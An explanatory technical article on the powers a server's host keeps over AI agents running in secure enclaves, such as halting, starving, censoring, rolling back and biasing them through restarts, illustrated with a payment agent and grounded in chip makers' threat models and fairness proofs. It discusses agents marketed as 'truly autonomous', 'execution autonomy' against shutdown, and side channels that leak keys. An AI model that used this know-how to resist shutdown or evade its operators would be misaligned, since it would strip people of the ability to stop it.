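# What Host Machine Operators Can Do to AI Agents Running in Secure Enclaves

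## Enclaves, hosts and the three things a host can still do

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the processor shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the people who administer it. Companies use enclaves to handle personal and financial data on rented servers without letting the servers' owners read it. Since 2024, developers have also put AI agents inside enclaves. These are programs that use a language model to choose actions and then carry them out, for instance by posting messages or spending money. An enclave can hide an agent's passwords and keys from the server's owner, and even from the developer who wrote the agent.

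An enclave cannot keep its server switched on. The server's owner can still cut the power, slow the agent down or unplug the network cable, all without knowing any secret. The extent of this control matters to people who build these agents, people who do business with them, and anyone who may one day want to stop one.

### Secrecy without a guarantee of service

Computer security has three classic aims. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access to information. A system can meet some of these aims without meeting all three. If a machine loses power, a program on it that nobody can read or alter keeps its confidentiality and integrity but is no longer available.

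Engineers call the hardware feature that creates enclaves a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The main examples on servers are Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA. The usual definition comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE as giving some assurance of three things: outsiders cannot view the data in use inside it, cannot change that data, and cannot change the code. Outsiders include other programs, the operating system, the administrators and the owner of the infrastructure. The definition does not cover availability, and the same document places attacks on availability outside what current hardware addresses.

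An enclave's protections don't guarantee that it will keep running, because it has no processor, memory chips or network card to itself and the system software decides how much of each it gets. According to *Sanctorum* (2018), a design for a small program that enforces enclave protection, the operating system cannot modify anything in an enclave, but it can deny the enclave service or destroy it because it allocates the machine's resources. Destroying the enclave does not reveal or falsify anything in it. Encryption lets a processor protect a secret on a hostile machine, but it cannot supply electricity or running time.

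The same point follows from a formal definition of integrity. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) compares what a protected program does on a hostile machine with a reference sequence of events, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. If the run stops early, integrity requires only that the events so far match the beginning of that sequence, a₁, …, aₖ for some k ≤ n. Since k can be zero, a host that never calls the protected code still satisfies the definition.

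### How an enclave works, and how strangers check it

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes a three-step cycle. The processor reads encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key that belongs to the running workload. The program works on the decrypted data inside the TEE. The processor then encrypts the result before writing it back to memory. The operating system never gets the key, so an administrator who copies the memory sees only encrypted data.

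SGX protects a single process, while TDX, SEV-SNP and CCA protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. One server can run many virtual machines under a supervising program called a hypervisor. Both kinds of enclave depend on the host to communicate with the outside world. *SGX-LKL* (2019) explains that code in an SGX enclave cannot perform input or output directly and must go through the untrusted host.

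A stranger who wants to deal with a program in an enclave needs to know which program is in there. Remote attestation answers that question, and a typical exchange runs as follows:

1. The stranger sends a fresh random challenge.
2. The processor takes a hash of the code in the enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the challenge with a key buried in the chip, and the chip maker's certificate vouches for that key.
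4. The stranger checks the signature and the certificate, compares the fingerprint with that of the code they expected, and confirms that the challenge is the one they sent.

The signed report can also carry an encryption key, which the stranger can use to open a private channel that ends inside that enclave. The report establishes the enclave's state only at the moment of signing, so it can't show whether the enclave will still be running an hour later.

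An enclave stores data that has to survive a restart encrypted on the host's disk. ANSSI describes two ways for the enclave to recover the decryption key. The hardware can bind the key to that machine, or a trusted third party can release it to any enclave that passes attestation. Encrypting data so that only the same enclave code can read it again, usually on the same processor, is called sealing.

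Researchers have regularly found ways around enclave protections in the ten years since they appeared, and ANSSI tells users not to rely on them against a provider they consider hostile. A skilled host may therefore also be able to steal an agent's secrets. The powers that matter most here are those a host keeps even when every part of the enclave works as designed.

### One agent and five parties

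Suppose an agent that pays a supplier runs in an enclave on a single rented server. It holds a wallet key, the secret number that authorises payments from a cryptocurrency account. Each day it reads an invoice, sends the details to a language model for checking, and signs a payment. It must sign before noon, because the supplier does not ship if the payment is late.

Several parties stand around even this simple program. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, separate the cloud operator, the model provider, the agent provider, the providers of outside tools and the user. For the payment agent the cast looks like this:

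- The **host operator** rents out the server and controls its power, hypervisor, disk and network connection.
- The **deployer** wrote the agent and launched it.
- The **chip maker** built the processor and certified the key that signs attestations.
- The **model provider** runs the language model, on other machines, and can turn the agent's requests away.
- The **counterparty** is the supplier, who relies on the payment and may never have met any of the others.

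Everybody has to trust the chip maker, even though it can't switch off the server. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a chip maker working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake enclave, and nothing in the protocol would prevent it.

Deployers often want to lock themselves out of the enclave, because nobody will believe that an agent controls its own money if its author keeps a copy of the key. So the program generates the key inside the enclave after launch and contains no instruction for exporting it. Outsiders can confirm this by reading the published code and comparing its fingerprint with the attested one. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative study of agents that outlast their owners, states that "no one—its deployer included" can then extract the keys, inspect the agent's state or sign in its place.

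That lockout prevents reading and signing, but the host still controls the machine's power, running time and network connection, none of which depends on the key. If anything, the lockout strengthens the host's position. A deployer with a spare key could move the money or restart the agent on another server, but if the only copy of the key is sealed to one machine, a host who leaves that machine off freezes the wallet for everyone, including the host.

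### Halting, starving and censoring

**Halting** means stopping the enclave, destroying it or refusing to restart it. ANSSI calls it obvious that someone with privileged or physical access to the host can shut down the whole system or one particular virtual machine. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, sells Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines that a customer carves out of a rented machine called the parent instance. One command, *nitro-cli terminate-enclave*, ends a single enclave by name or, with the option "--all", every enclave the current user owns. The host role is split between Amazon, which runs the physical server, and the customer, who runs the parent instance and can terminate the enclave from there without Amazon's help.

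**Starving** means leaving the enclave running with too little processor time, memory, storage or bandwidth to do its work. A hypervisor decides which virtual machine runs and for how long. If the payment agent needs one second of processor time for its daily task and the hypervisor grants it one millisecond a minute, the task takes a thousand minutes, or nearly seventeen hours. According to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), no virtual-machine TEE can guarantee that its guest makes progress, because an untrusted hypervisor controls scheduling.

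**Censoring** means blocking or delaying some or all of the enclave's messages. This is easy on Nitro, where an enclave has no persistent storage or outside network and can communicate only through a local socket to the parent instance (AWS, *What is Nitro Enclaves?*). If the enclave needs Amazon's key management service, a relay program on the parent carries the traffic. Whoever runs the parent cannot read that traffic because it is encrypted (AWS, *Nitro Enclaves concepts*), but they can stop the relay. Faster or more reliable enclave code would not prevent this. According to *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022), a design might guarantee how quickly an enclave handles a message once it arrives, but not that the message will arrive over an untrusted network.

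### What the host of the payment agent can see, change and stop

The host can read the agent's program before it starts, because the host loads the unencrypted image into memory. The image therefore can't contain secrets, so the agent generates its key only after launch. Once the agent is running, the host can observe when it is busy, how much processor time it uses, which addresses it contacts and how much data it sends. The invoice, the model's answer and the key stay hidden if the connections are encrypted and the code is carefully written.

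Careless code could reveal the key itself. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives an example that applies directly to a wallet. A simple version of the arithmetic behind many digital signatures goes through a secret number bit by bit, performing a doubling for each 0 and a doubling plus an addition for each 1. The addition takes extra time and power, so a host with a power meter on the processor could work out the bits from its power use. A programmer can prevent this by adding a dummy addition for every 0.

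The host can change the program before launch, but then the fingerprint no longer matches, attestation exposes the change, and the altered program cannot unseal the old key. After launch, the host cannot rewrite the agent's instructions or redirect the payment to its own account. It does control much of what reaches the agent from outside, and ANSSI advises developers to treat all input from the host as untrusted. Saved data is also vulnerable because the host can restart the agent from an old copy, which is called rollback. The payment agent, if restored to yesterday's state, might have no record of a payment it has already made. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists rollback protection as a grey area that varies between chip designs.

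The host can freely stop the agent from acting. It can halt the server at 11:50, starve the agent of resources from midnight, or let every message through except the one that carries the signed payment. These cases differ inside the enclave, since a censored agent has done all its work and holds the signed payment in memory, but in each case the supplier sees only that no payment has arrived at noon. A missing message carries no signature, so the supplier has nothing to check and can't confidently blame anyone. The deadline also makes the host's job easier, because interfering for one morning does as much damage to that day's payment as destroying the agent.

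Delays also occur without a hostile host, which makes deliberate ones harder to identify. Bodea and colleagues used records of real cloud traffic to simulate 10,000 agents over twelve hours, each in its own confidential virtual machine. The simulation included no hostile host, yet while the median wait for scheduling was about 1.8 seconds, the slowest one per cent of waits exceeded 38 seconds. A wait that long wouldn't matter to an agent that starts work at eight with a noon deadline, but it could make one that starts at 11:59 miss it.

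### Why people rely on these agents

Builders present some enclave agents as independent of any human. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* introduced TEE_HEE, an agent with a social media account and an Ethereum wallet, as "truly autonomous" and as the exclusive owner of its account. *truth of AI Agent*, by the hosting company Phala, dates the agent's launch to October 2024 and says that the TEE makes agents "unruggable", slang for a project whose insiders cannot steal the money. An enclave can give an agent exclusive ownership of an account, which depends on who holds the password, but independence from the person who runs the server is a larger claim.

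Researchers have objected to the looser use of "autonomous". *VET Your Agent* (2025) argues that meaningful autonomy requires independence from the host, and that an agent's autonomy is nominal if the host can override it, impersonate it or manipulate its outputs. A sound enclave largely meets that test, but the host could still shut down an agent that met it fully. Allen and colleagues draw a distinction that fits the payment agent better. They call the capacity to act on one's own perception and learning "intelligence autonomy", and resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown "execution autonomy". Today's agents have considerable intelligence autonomy, but giving one a wallet adds no execution autonomy, because administrators can still shut down the servers.

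The difference matters in practice once other people or programs commit money because of an attestation. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes a scheme in which a blockchain contract can require an attestation with each request and carry out the request only if the agent's code matches an approved fingerprint and runs in real hardware. This stops an impostor from spending the agent's money. A supplier who checks the payment agent this way learns that its current payment order is genuine. Any later order still depends on the host operator, whom the check does not cover and whom the supplier may be unable to identify.

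## What chip designers promise and what they leave out

A threat model lists the attackers and attacks that a security design has to withstand. Chip makers publish one for each kind of enclave, so a deployer can check whether the chip maker promises that a payment agent will keep running. AMD, Intel and Arm all decline to promise this, each in a sentence or two.

### Exclusions in the makers' own words

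AMD (2020) gave the fullest account, in the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP. It separates availability for the host from availability for the guest (a virtual machine running under the host's hypervisor). AMD guarantees that the hypervisor keeps control of the machine whatever a guest does. The hypervisor can always take the processor back, for example when a hardware timer fires, and can "terminate a guest at any time without the consent of that VM". AMD does not guarantee the minimum running time a customer might want, because nothing stops a hostile hypervisor from declining to run "some or all" of a guest.

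AMD kept this position even as the rest of its threat model changed greatly. For the first two versions of the technology, from 2016 and 2017, AMD assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that has bugs but is run by honest people. For SEV-SNP, it assumed a malicious hypervisor that may work with other software on the machine to attack the guest. AMD added hardware checks to stop such a hypervisor from corrupting a guest's memory or replacing it with an old copy, but still left the guest's running time unprotected. AMD still lists the paper on its developer page, beside a manual dated March 2026.

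Intel calls a virtual machine under TDX a trust domain. In its white paper on TDX, Intel describes the hypervisor as the resource manager and says that protecting a trust domain from denial of service by the hypervisor is "not a security objective of Intel TDX". In a later specification for Linux guests, Intel explains that this is because the hypervisor fully controls the guest's resources and so can deny it service by default.

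Arm calls its protected virtual machines Realms, and the open-source project Trusted Firmware maintains the reference software that manages them. Trusted Firmware's *Threat Analysis components* states that "Availability of Realm world is out of scope", then requires that no Realm significantly affect the host's availability. A threat table by Arm (2022) lists denial of service to a Realm with the explanation that "it is scheduled by OS/Hyp", meaning the operating system or hypervisor.

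The developer manuals for SGX and Nitro make the host's control over enclaves fairly clear. Intel's developer guide for SGX explains that untrusted code outside an enclave loads and manages it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)*, the processor may invalidate "at will" the records that make enclave memory usable, so software has to be ready for that at any time. On Nitro, the customer reserves processors and memory for every enclave in advance on the parent instance, as AWS's *Working with multiple enclaves* explains.

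| Enclave type | Powers the host keeps | Position on denial of service by the host | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Loads and manages the enclave | Software must be ready to lose enclave memory at any time | Intel; Linux kernel documentation |
| Intel TDX | Creates, schedules and deletes the trust domain | "not a security objective" | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Takes back the processor or terminates the guest | No minimum running time | AMD |
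| Arm CCA | Schedules Realms and allots their memory | "out of scope" | Trusted Firmware |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Sets aside processors and memory, carries all traffic | The parent's user can terminate the enclave | AWS; AWS |

Nvidia's confidential GPUs let a protected virtual machine run a language model without exposing the model to the host, but they do not prevent the host from stopping it. The GPU works only for the virtual machine that drives it, so the host can stop the model by stopping the virtual machine or withdrawing the GPU from it.

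### Why the host has to be able to interrupt

A cloud server runs programs for many customers at once, and software divides the processor time and memory among them. On older machines, the software that managed a resource could also read it. Under Arm's (2024) specification for the software that manages Realms, the host can still manage a Realm's memory and processor time, but only the customer has the right to access what is inside.

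An enclave that the host could not manage would be dangerous to everyone else on the machine. *Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors* (Busi, Noorman and colleagues, 2020) works with Sancus, a research enclave design for a 16-bit processor with at most 64 kilobytes of memory. While an enclave is running, the original version of Sancus ignores interrupts, the signals that make a processor drop its current work and run other code. As a result, "if an enclaved module goes into an infinite loop, the system cannot progress". An ordinary bug could cause this. On a rented server, a customer could also do it on purpose and take over the machine while paying for only one enclave.

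Sancus ignored interrupts to protect secrecy, and Busi and colleagues illustrate the risk with an enclave that checks a password. A correct password takes 18 processor cycles and a wrong one 16, so anyone who times the check can tell them apart. The programmer can pad the shorter path until the totals match. But a processor finishes its current instruction before it responds to an interrupt, and at one point one path is running a four-cycle instruction while the other is running a one-cycle instruction. The host can interrupt there and time the response to learn which path the enclave took. Busi and colleagues redesigned the interrupt mechanism and proved that an attacker learns no more from the new version than from the one without interrupts. Their design relies on instructions with predictable timing, which large server processors lack. Even so, the proof shows that an enclave can be interruptible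 and keep its secrets, so the host's power to interrupt isn't simply a leftover weakness in the isolation.

On Intel's larger processors, Strackx and Piessens (2017), in *The Heisenberg Defense*, wrote down what any practical protection for SGX must leave intact. They were trying to stop a host from spying on an enclave through its use of memory, and the simplest remedies would have let the enclave lock its memory in place or switch off interrupts. They ruled both out. Their list of operational guarantees requires that:

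- the host can always remove any page of enclave memory (a page is a small fixed-size block);
- the hardware helps the host choose pages that the enclave is not using much;
- no enclave can hold on to memory or to the processor;
- a correctly written enclave never gets stuck, provided the system is not under attack.

The proviso in the last item matters to the payment agent. Strackx and Piessens protect the enclave's progress only while the host behaves, but they put no conditions on protecting the host's control. They also dismiss having enclaves and system software negotiate over memory as too complex for a cloud, where an operating system inside a virtual machine and the hypervisor below it manage the same memory.

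Other designers also excluded denial of service from their promises. *Sanctorum* describes it as "impossible to defend against in this setting", though its design does ensure that an operating system can stop a runaway enclave. *MI6* (Bourgeat, Lebedev and colleagues, 2018) presents a processor with much stronger isolation, which keeps enclaves apart even in its caches and memory queues. This slows protected programs by about 16.4 per cent on average, and the design still doesn't cover denial of service. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), by Google engineers, lists denying service to the host as one of three goals an attacker might have, along with leaking a trust domain's secrets and manipulating its behaviour, but does not list denying service to the trust domain.

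These arguments show that a host must be able to interrupt an enclave, but not that it must be able to withhold processor time forever. A processor could in principle reserve one second of every minute for an enclave and leave the host the rest, and researchers have tried such reservations on small processors. AMD's promise to the hypervisor rules this out because it includes the right to terminate a guest at any time. A cloud company can use that right for routine tasks, such as removing a customer who has stopped paying or emptying a server before a repair. Even if the chip reserved time for an enclave, someone could still stop the enclave by cutting the server's power.

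### Processor time, memory, storage and restart

A virtual machine runs on virtual processors, which run only when the hypervisor gives them time on a real one. On TDX, the hypervisor calls the TDX module, a piece of software signed by Intel, to start the trust domain. The trust domain runs until an event forces an exit. The module then saves the processor's registers in protected memory, wipes them so that the hypervisor can't read them, and returns control to the hypervisor. The trust domain resumes from the same point when the hypervisor next restarts it, which could be a microsecond or a week later. No code inside runs in between, so the payment agent can't raise an alarm or save its work.

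AMD's phrase "some or all" points to a subtler form of starvation, in which a host runs one of the agent's virtual processors and holds back another. If the running one needs a result from the other, the agent stalls although the machine appears busy. Hosts can also ration less visible resources. AMD's chips let a hypervisor allocate cache space and memory bandwidth, and researchers have used these controls to spy on SEV-SNP guests. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* places that attack outside the published threat model. A Nitro enclave, by contrast, has its own processors, set aside from the parent's. In AWS's example, four enclaves with four virtual processors each need a rented machine with at least eighteen, because the parent must keep two. The parent's user sets the enclave's share before launch and can afterwards interfere more directly, through the network relay or the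 termination command.

A host can also pause an agent by suspending the entire machine. Arm's security model (2021) lets host software decide when to enter system suspend, a low-power state that preserves memory. It requires the restored system to be indistinguishable from one that never paused, except for short-lived things such as network connections. An agent could therefore resume with its memory intact but its connections lost and its deadline passed. How well it could detect the gap depends on its source of time, which a host may also be able to falsify.

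Control over memory gives the host a second way to interfere with an enclave. SGX lets the operating system move encrypted pages of enclave memory to ordinary storage and bring them back later. If the enclave needs a missing page, it stops at that instruction until the operating system returns the page, which the operating system is free never to do. Arm's hosts add and remove Realm memory through requests much like those for any other virtual machine (Arm, 2025), and the firmware wipes each four-kilobyte block before anyone else can use it. *Sanctorum* narrows the host's power by preventing the operating system from taking individual pages that an enclave has not given up, because the resulting errors would reveal what the enclave was doing. The operating system can still interrupt the enclave and then destroy it entirely.

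Integrity protection gives a hostile host one more way to stop an agent. AMD guarantees that a guest reading its private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error. On TDX, a failed integrity check ends the trust domain. Both rules prevent an agent from acting on false data, but a host that only wants to stop the agent can still interrupt or crash it by tampering with its memory.

Storage is simpler because the host owns the disk. AMD points out that its protections cover only data in use and recommends encrypting the whole disk. Encryption stops the host from reading the payment agent's records, but the host can still delete them, delay access to them or return an old copy. A Nitro enclave relies on its parent, or on a service it reaches through the parent, to store any data it has to keep.

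The host can use all of these powers when an agent restarts. The key that encrypts SGX memory is lost when the machine loses power, according to the Linux kernel documentation, and Arm requires a full system reset to erase a Realm's temporary state or make it unusable. An agent that was halfway through a payment cannot continue from where it stopped. To start it again, the host has to load the program, give it memory and processor time, attach the right disk and connect it to the network.

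Under Arm's specification, an enclave, called a Realm, cannot restart itself. A Realm is first new, then active, then off. Once off, it can only be destroyed. Even a reboot request from inside the Realm turns it off, so the host must build a new Realm before the program can run again. The specification's rule that "If a Realm is live, it cannot be destroyed" does not protect against shutdown, because "live" means only that the Realm still owns certain blocks of memory, and the host has commands to remove those first. Nitro enclaves similarly depend on their parent instance to run again. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud accounts for security problems, advises customers whose parent instance has stopped to start it and then relaunch the enclave, or to automate both steps.

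### What a censoring host can see

All of the payment agent's messages pass through the host. On AMD and Intel chips, a protected virtual machine places outgoing data in shared memory that its own encryption does not cover, and the host's software moves the data to the network card. Incoming data takes the reverse route. AMD tells developers to protect this traffic with a protocol such as HTTPS, which encrypts the content and exposes any alteration, but the host can still drop or delay messages.

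How selectively the host can block the agent's messages depends on what it can still see. Suppose the agent fetches an invoice from the supplier at nine o'clock, sends it to the model provider a minute later, and passes a signed payment of a few hundred bytes to a cryptocurrency server at 11:50. The host sees three network addresses and the size and time of each message. Often it also sees the servers' names, because the agent looks them up through the host's network and the opening message of an encrypted connection commonly includes the name. With this information, the host can block payments while the rest of the agent's work goes on normally. It can instead block the invoice, and then the agent may never learn that a payment was due.

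The host learns less if the agent sends everything through one relay server elsewhere, because it then sees a single destination and has to guess the rest from message size and timing. The agent could remove those clues by sending one message of exactly four kilobytes every minute and filling the unused ones with random data. That comes to 1,440 messages and less than six megabytes a day. To stop the payment, the host would then have to block every message until noon. The other people who deal with the agent would notice the silence, but the block would still work. Disguising the traffic makes targeted censorship harder, but it can't prevent the host from cutting the agent off completely.

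Even when the agent does not disguise its traffic, the host cannot always tell its actions apart. If the agent pays two suppliers through the same server, at about the same time and in messages of the same size, a host that wants to block only one of the payments cannot tell from the traffic which one it is. It would need outside information, such as the fact that one supplier always sends its invoice on a Tuesday.

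The host can also learn from activity inside the enclave. Strackx and Piessens describe an SGX enclave that analyses a patient's genes and calls a particular function only when it finds a certain mutation. The operating system removes the page holding that function, and if the enclave then tries to use the page, the operating system learns that the patient has the mutation. The same technique would work on a carelessly written payment agent whose signing routine had a page to itself. The host would then know when to stop the machine, before the agent had produced a message to block. AMD does not claim to prevent the host from using memory accesses and performance counters to identify the program a guest is running. Even better isolation would not hide when a program communicates. Bourgeat and colleagues define strong isolation as meaning that an attacker on the same machine is no better able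 to extract a secret than one on a different machine, and they accept that the distant attacker can measure how long the enclave takes to respond.

### Proof that goes out of date

An agent can also lose the ability to prove what it is while it keeps running. On TDX, when an outsider asks for an attestation, the trust domain gets a report from the TDX module, with an integrity code that only the same machine can check. The trust domain then asks the hypervisor to pass the report to a special SGX enclave, which verifies the integrity code and signs a version that outsiders can rely on. The hypervisor cannot forge the result, but it can drop the request or the reply. The agent would still hold its wallet key and run approved code, but a new supplier would have no way of knowing that.

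A careful stranger checks whether the machine has the latest security fixes as well as whether the signature is valid. Intel gives each protected component a version number and publishes the minimum that counts as up to date. When Intel repairs a flaw, it raises the minimum, and machines that install the repair get a new attestation key. Installing it is largely up to the host. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, much of the logic and policy for updating the TDX module sits in ordinary software on the host's side. If the host delays the update, the agent's attestations accurately show an outdated machine, and a cautious supplier or an automated contract may reject them. The delay looks like poor maintenance to outsiders, whether or not it is deliberate.

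The chip maker also has a continuing role, although it has no access to the server. Arm's security model requires a verifier to check whether the platform's hardware or firmware has been revoked, and to use information about how the hardware was manufactured and which firmware was released. The verifier needs this data for as long as the agent deals with strangers. Much of it expires, so a saved copy helps only for a while.

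Enclaves can lose the ability to prove they are genuine when a chip maker ends a service they depend on, as happened with Intel's older attestation service for SGX. A verifier sent each enclave's signed statement to Intel's servers, which checked it and returned a signed result. Intel shut the service down in April 2025 and directed users to a newer scheme, in which verifiers download Intel's certificates and revocation lists and do the checking themselves. Deployers on recent processors could switch by rewriting their software, but the earliest SGX processors do not support the newer scheme. An enclave on one of those processors could still run and unseal its old data after the shutdown, but it could no longer get Intel to confirm to a remote party that it was genuine.

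## What proofs say about keeping a program running on someone else's machine

The chip makers' exclusions describe particular products, and a maker could promise more for its next chip. Theorems cover every program that anyone could write under the stated conditions. The relevant ones, several of which are decades older than enclaves, show that no program can be guaranteed to make progress on a single hostile host. They also show how many hosts are needed to guarantee progress.

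### A single host

Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017), in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, model an enclave as a box that its host operates with two commands. *Install* loads a program. *Resume* gives the program an input, runs it, and returns the output to the host with a signed attestation. The program keeps its memory from one call to the next, and the host can neither tamper with that memory nor forge a signature. Within this model, a short argument shows that no program can force its own progress:

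1. Take any program that a deployer might install to send a payment by noon.
2. The program runs only when the host calls *resume*.
3. Everything it produces, whether a payment, a complaint or a call for help, goes to the host.
4. A host can therefore refuse to call *resume*, or call it and discard every output. Nothing reaches the supplier by noon.
5. The host can do this to any program, so no program guarantees the payment.

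The conclusion holds unless a premise changes, for example if the enclave has a network link outside the host's control or another copy of the program runs elsewhere.

Formal proofs about real enclave designs have the same gap. *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) gives computer-checked proofs that an idealised enclave has integrity, confidentiality and secure measurement (its fingerprint identifies the program correctly), but it does not prove availability. The paper also shows that SGX and a research processor called Sanctum match the idealised enclave under certain assumptions.

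A similar argument shows why the supplier cannot tell who is to blame when no payment arrives. Suppose the host halts the agent on Monday and discards its signed payment on Tuesday. On Wednesday the host is honest, but a network fault delays the payment until the afternoon. By noon on each day, the supplier's computer has received the same messages. It can base its verdict only on those messages, so it reaches the same verdict each day and must sometimes be wrong. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) likewise points out that in any system with no limit on delays and no separate way to detect failures, one process cannot tell whether another has died or is running very slowly.

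Regular check-ins help a little. If the supplier sends a fresh random number at 11:40 and gets it back at 11:41 with the agent's signature, the agent was running at some moment in that minute. Suppose the network always delivers a message within two seconds and a healthy agent always answers within one. If no reply arrives within five seconds, the supplier knows that something is wrong on the host's side, but not whether the host halted, starved or censored the agent, or whether the host's building lost power. Without a known limit on delay, the supplier cannot be sure that anything is wrong.

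### Choosing a result by stopping the program

A host that can only stop a program can still influence the program's decisions if it sees the result before anyone else relies on it. In what is called selective abort, the host lets through the results it likes and stops the program when it dislikes them. Choudhuri, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in an Unfair World*, give the example of a bidder who is the first to learn that she has lost an auction. She quits, claims a network failure, and tries again with a bid just above the one that beat her.

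Suppose the payment agent has two equally good suppliers, A and B, and picks one each morning by flipping a fair coin. The host operator owns shares in A. The order is encrypted, but the operator can see which supplier's address the agent contacts. If the address is B's, the operator blocks the message and restarts the agent. The agent has no record of the earlier flip, so it flips again.

With no restarts, A gets the order half the time. If the host may restart the agent *m* times, there are up to *m* + 1 draws, and the host fails only if every one of them comes out for B. That happens with probability (1/2)^(*m*+1), so

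P(A gets the order) = 1 − (1/2)^(*m*+1).

If the host can restart the program once, it has a 75 per cent chance of getting the draw it wants. Two restarts raise that chance to 87.5 per cent and nine raise it to 99.9 per cent, even though each draw is fair and every attestation is genuine.

The formula assumes that the draws are independent, that the host learns each result before it becomes final, that a restarted agent makes a new draw, and that nobody counts the restarts. A deadline limits *m*. If the agent draws at eleven and each restart takes 25 minutes, the host has time for only two restarts before noon.

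The same arithmetic applies to any step with a random outcome. A language model's output is usually partly random, so an agent might reject a doubtful invoice on one run and approve it on the next. If the agent approves the invoice one time in ten, a host that can restart it six times gets seven runs, and the probability of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent.

A deployer can remove the bias by breaking one of the assumptions:

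- **Hide the result.** The agent sends both suppliers messages of the same size at the same moment, and only the suppliers can read which of them has the order. The host can still restart the agent, but it does so blindly, and A's chance stays at one half.
- **Fix the result in advance.** The agent computes its choice from a random number that somebody else publishes at nine o'clock. Every restart then gives the same answer. The host can block the order but cannot get a different one.
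- **Record the result first.** The agent lodges an encrypted copy of its choice with an outside party before it acts, and looks it up after a restart. A copy on the host's own disk would not do, because the host could delete it.
- **Attach a consequence to silence.** If B gets the order whenever no message arrives by noon, a host that favours A gains nothing by stopping the agent. This works only if everyone knows which supplier the host prefers, since a host that secretly favoured B could stop the agent every day.

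Financial penalties are another deterrent. In *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, Bentov and Kumaresan (2014) designed schemes in which a party that quits after receiving the output pays a penalty everyone agreed to beforehand. Choudhuri and colleagues object that a penalty may not deter a cheater who greatly values being the only one to know the result, and that this knowledge often can't be priced.

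### The limit on fair coin flips

This kind of cheating also works without restarts. Two people who don't trust each other can flip a coin over the telephone using a protocol by the cryptographer Manuel Blum, but Moran, Naor and Segev explain in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* that it guarantees a fair coin only if neither of them quits early. If one of them sees the result first, dislikes it and hangs up, and the other then flips a coin alone, the quitter's preferred side comes up with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 75 per cent, the same as with one restart.

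More rounds of messages can reduce this advantage but never eliminate it. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proves that in any two-party protocol of *r* rounds, at least one party can bias the other's coin by an amount on the order of 1/*r*. When honest parties always agree on the coin, this bias is at least 1/(8*r* + 2). With one round, a cheating party can raise the probability of its preferred side from 50 to at least 60 per cent. The gain is at least 1.2 percentage points with ten rounds and 0.12 with a hundred.

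The proof tracks each party's fallback, which is the output it would give if the other party quit at that moment. Before the parties exchange any messages, their fallbacks are independent and match only by chance. By the end they always match, so some message in between must bring one party's fallback closer to the other's. A cheating party follows the protocol honestly up to that point and checks its own fallback. If the fallback is the outcome it wants, it sends one more message, so that the other party's fallback tends to match. Otherwise it quits immediately and leaves the other party with the older fallback. Cleve lists 4*r* + 1 cheating strategies, nearly all of this kind, and shows that their average bias is at least the stated minimum, so at least one of them must achieve it.

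The cheating party never forges a message or breaks a code. The result holds even when messages arrive in orderly rounds and the honest party notices immediately when the other quits.

Moran and colleagues later came close to the limit with a protocol whose bias is at most 1/(4*r* − *c*), where *c* is a constant. In each round the parties see a bit, which is meaningless until a secret, randomly chosen round and is the real coin from then on. A party that wants to quit on an unwelcome result cannot tell whether it has seen the result yet. According to *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri, 2018), this protocol relies on oblivious transfer, a cryptographic tool that lets someone receive one of two messages without the sender learning which. An older protocol needs only functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but its bias shrinks more slowly,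 in proportion to 1/√*r*.

Pass and colleagues point out that Cleve's limit still applies to enclaves without a trusted clock, even though the host cannot look inside to see the fallback. The host can collect the enclave's next message, hold it back, and report that the other party has gone silent. The enclave cannot check how long it has waited, so it gives its fallback. Once the host sees the fallback, it decides whether to deliver the message it is holding.

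### What clocks and a public record add

Cryptographers call a joint computation fair if either every party learns the result or none does. A coin flip is one example. Another is signing a contract, where neither side wants to hand over its signature without getting the other's. The proofs give different answers for different equipment:

| Equipment | What the parties can compute fairly | Source |
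|---|---|---|
| Enclaves for both parties, no trusted clocks | Not every function | Pass and colleagues |
| Enclaves with trusted clocks for both parties | Every function, but the honest party may wait up to twice as long | Pass and colleagues |
| An enclave with a trusted clock for one party only | Not every function, though a fair coin flip is possible | Pass and colleagues |
| Enclaves for both parties, no trusted clocks, and a public bulletin board | Every function | Choudhuri and colleagues |

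When both parties have clocks, their enclaves exchange the inputs privately and compute the result, but neither gives it to its owner yet. Each sets a release time so far in the future that it is effectively never. The enclaves then take turns sending acknowledgements, and each one that arrives halves the recipient's remaining wait. If both parties cooperate, the wait soon falls to zero. If one cuts the connection, its enclave is at most one halving ahead of the other. A party that cheats and learns the result by round *r* therefore cannot stop the honest party from learning it by round 2*r*.

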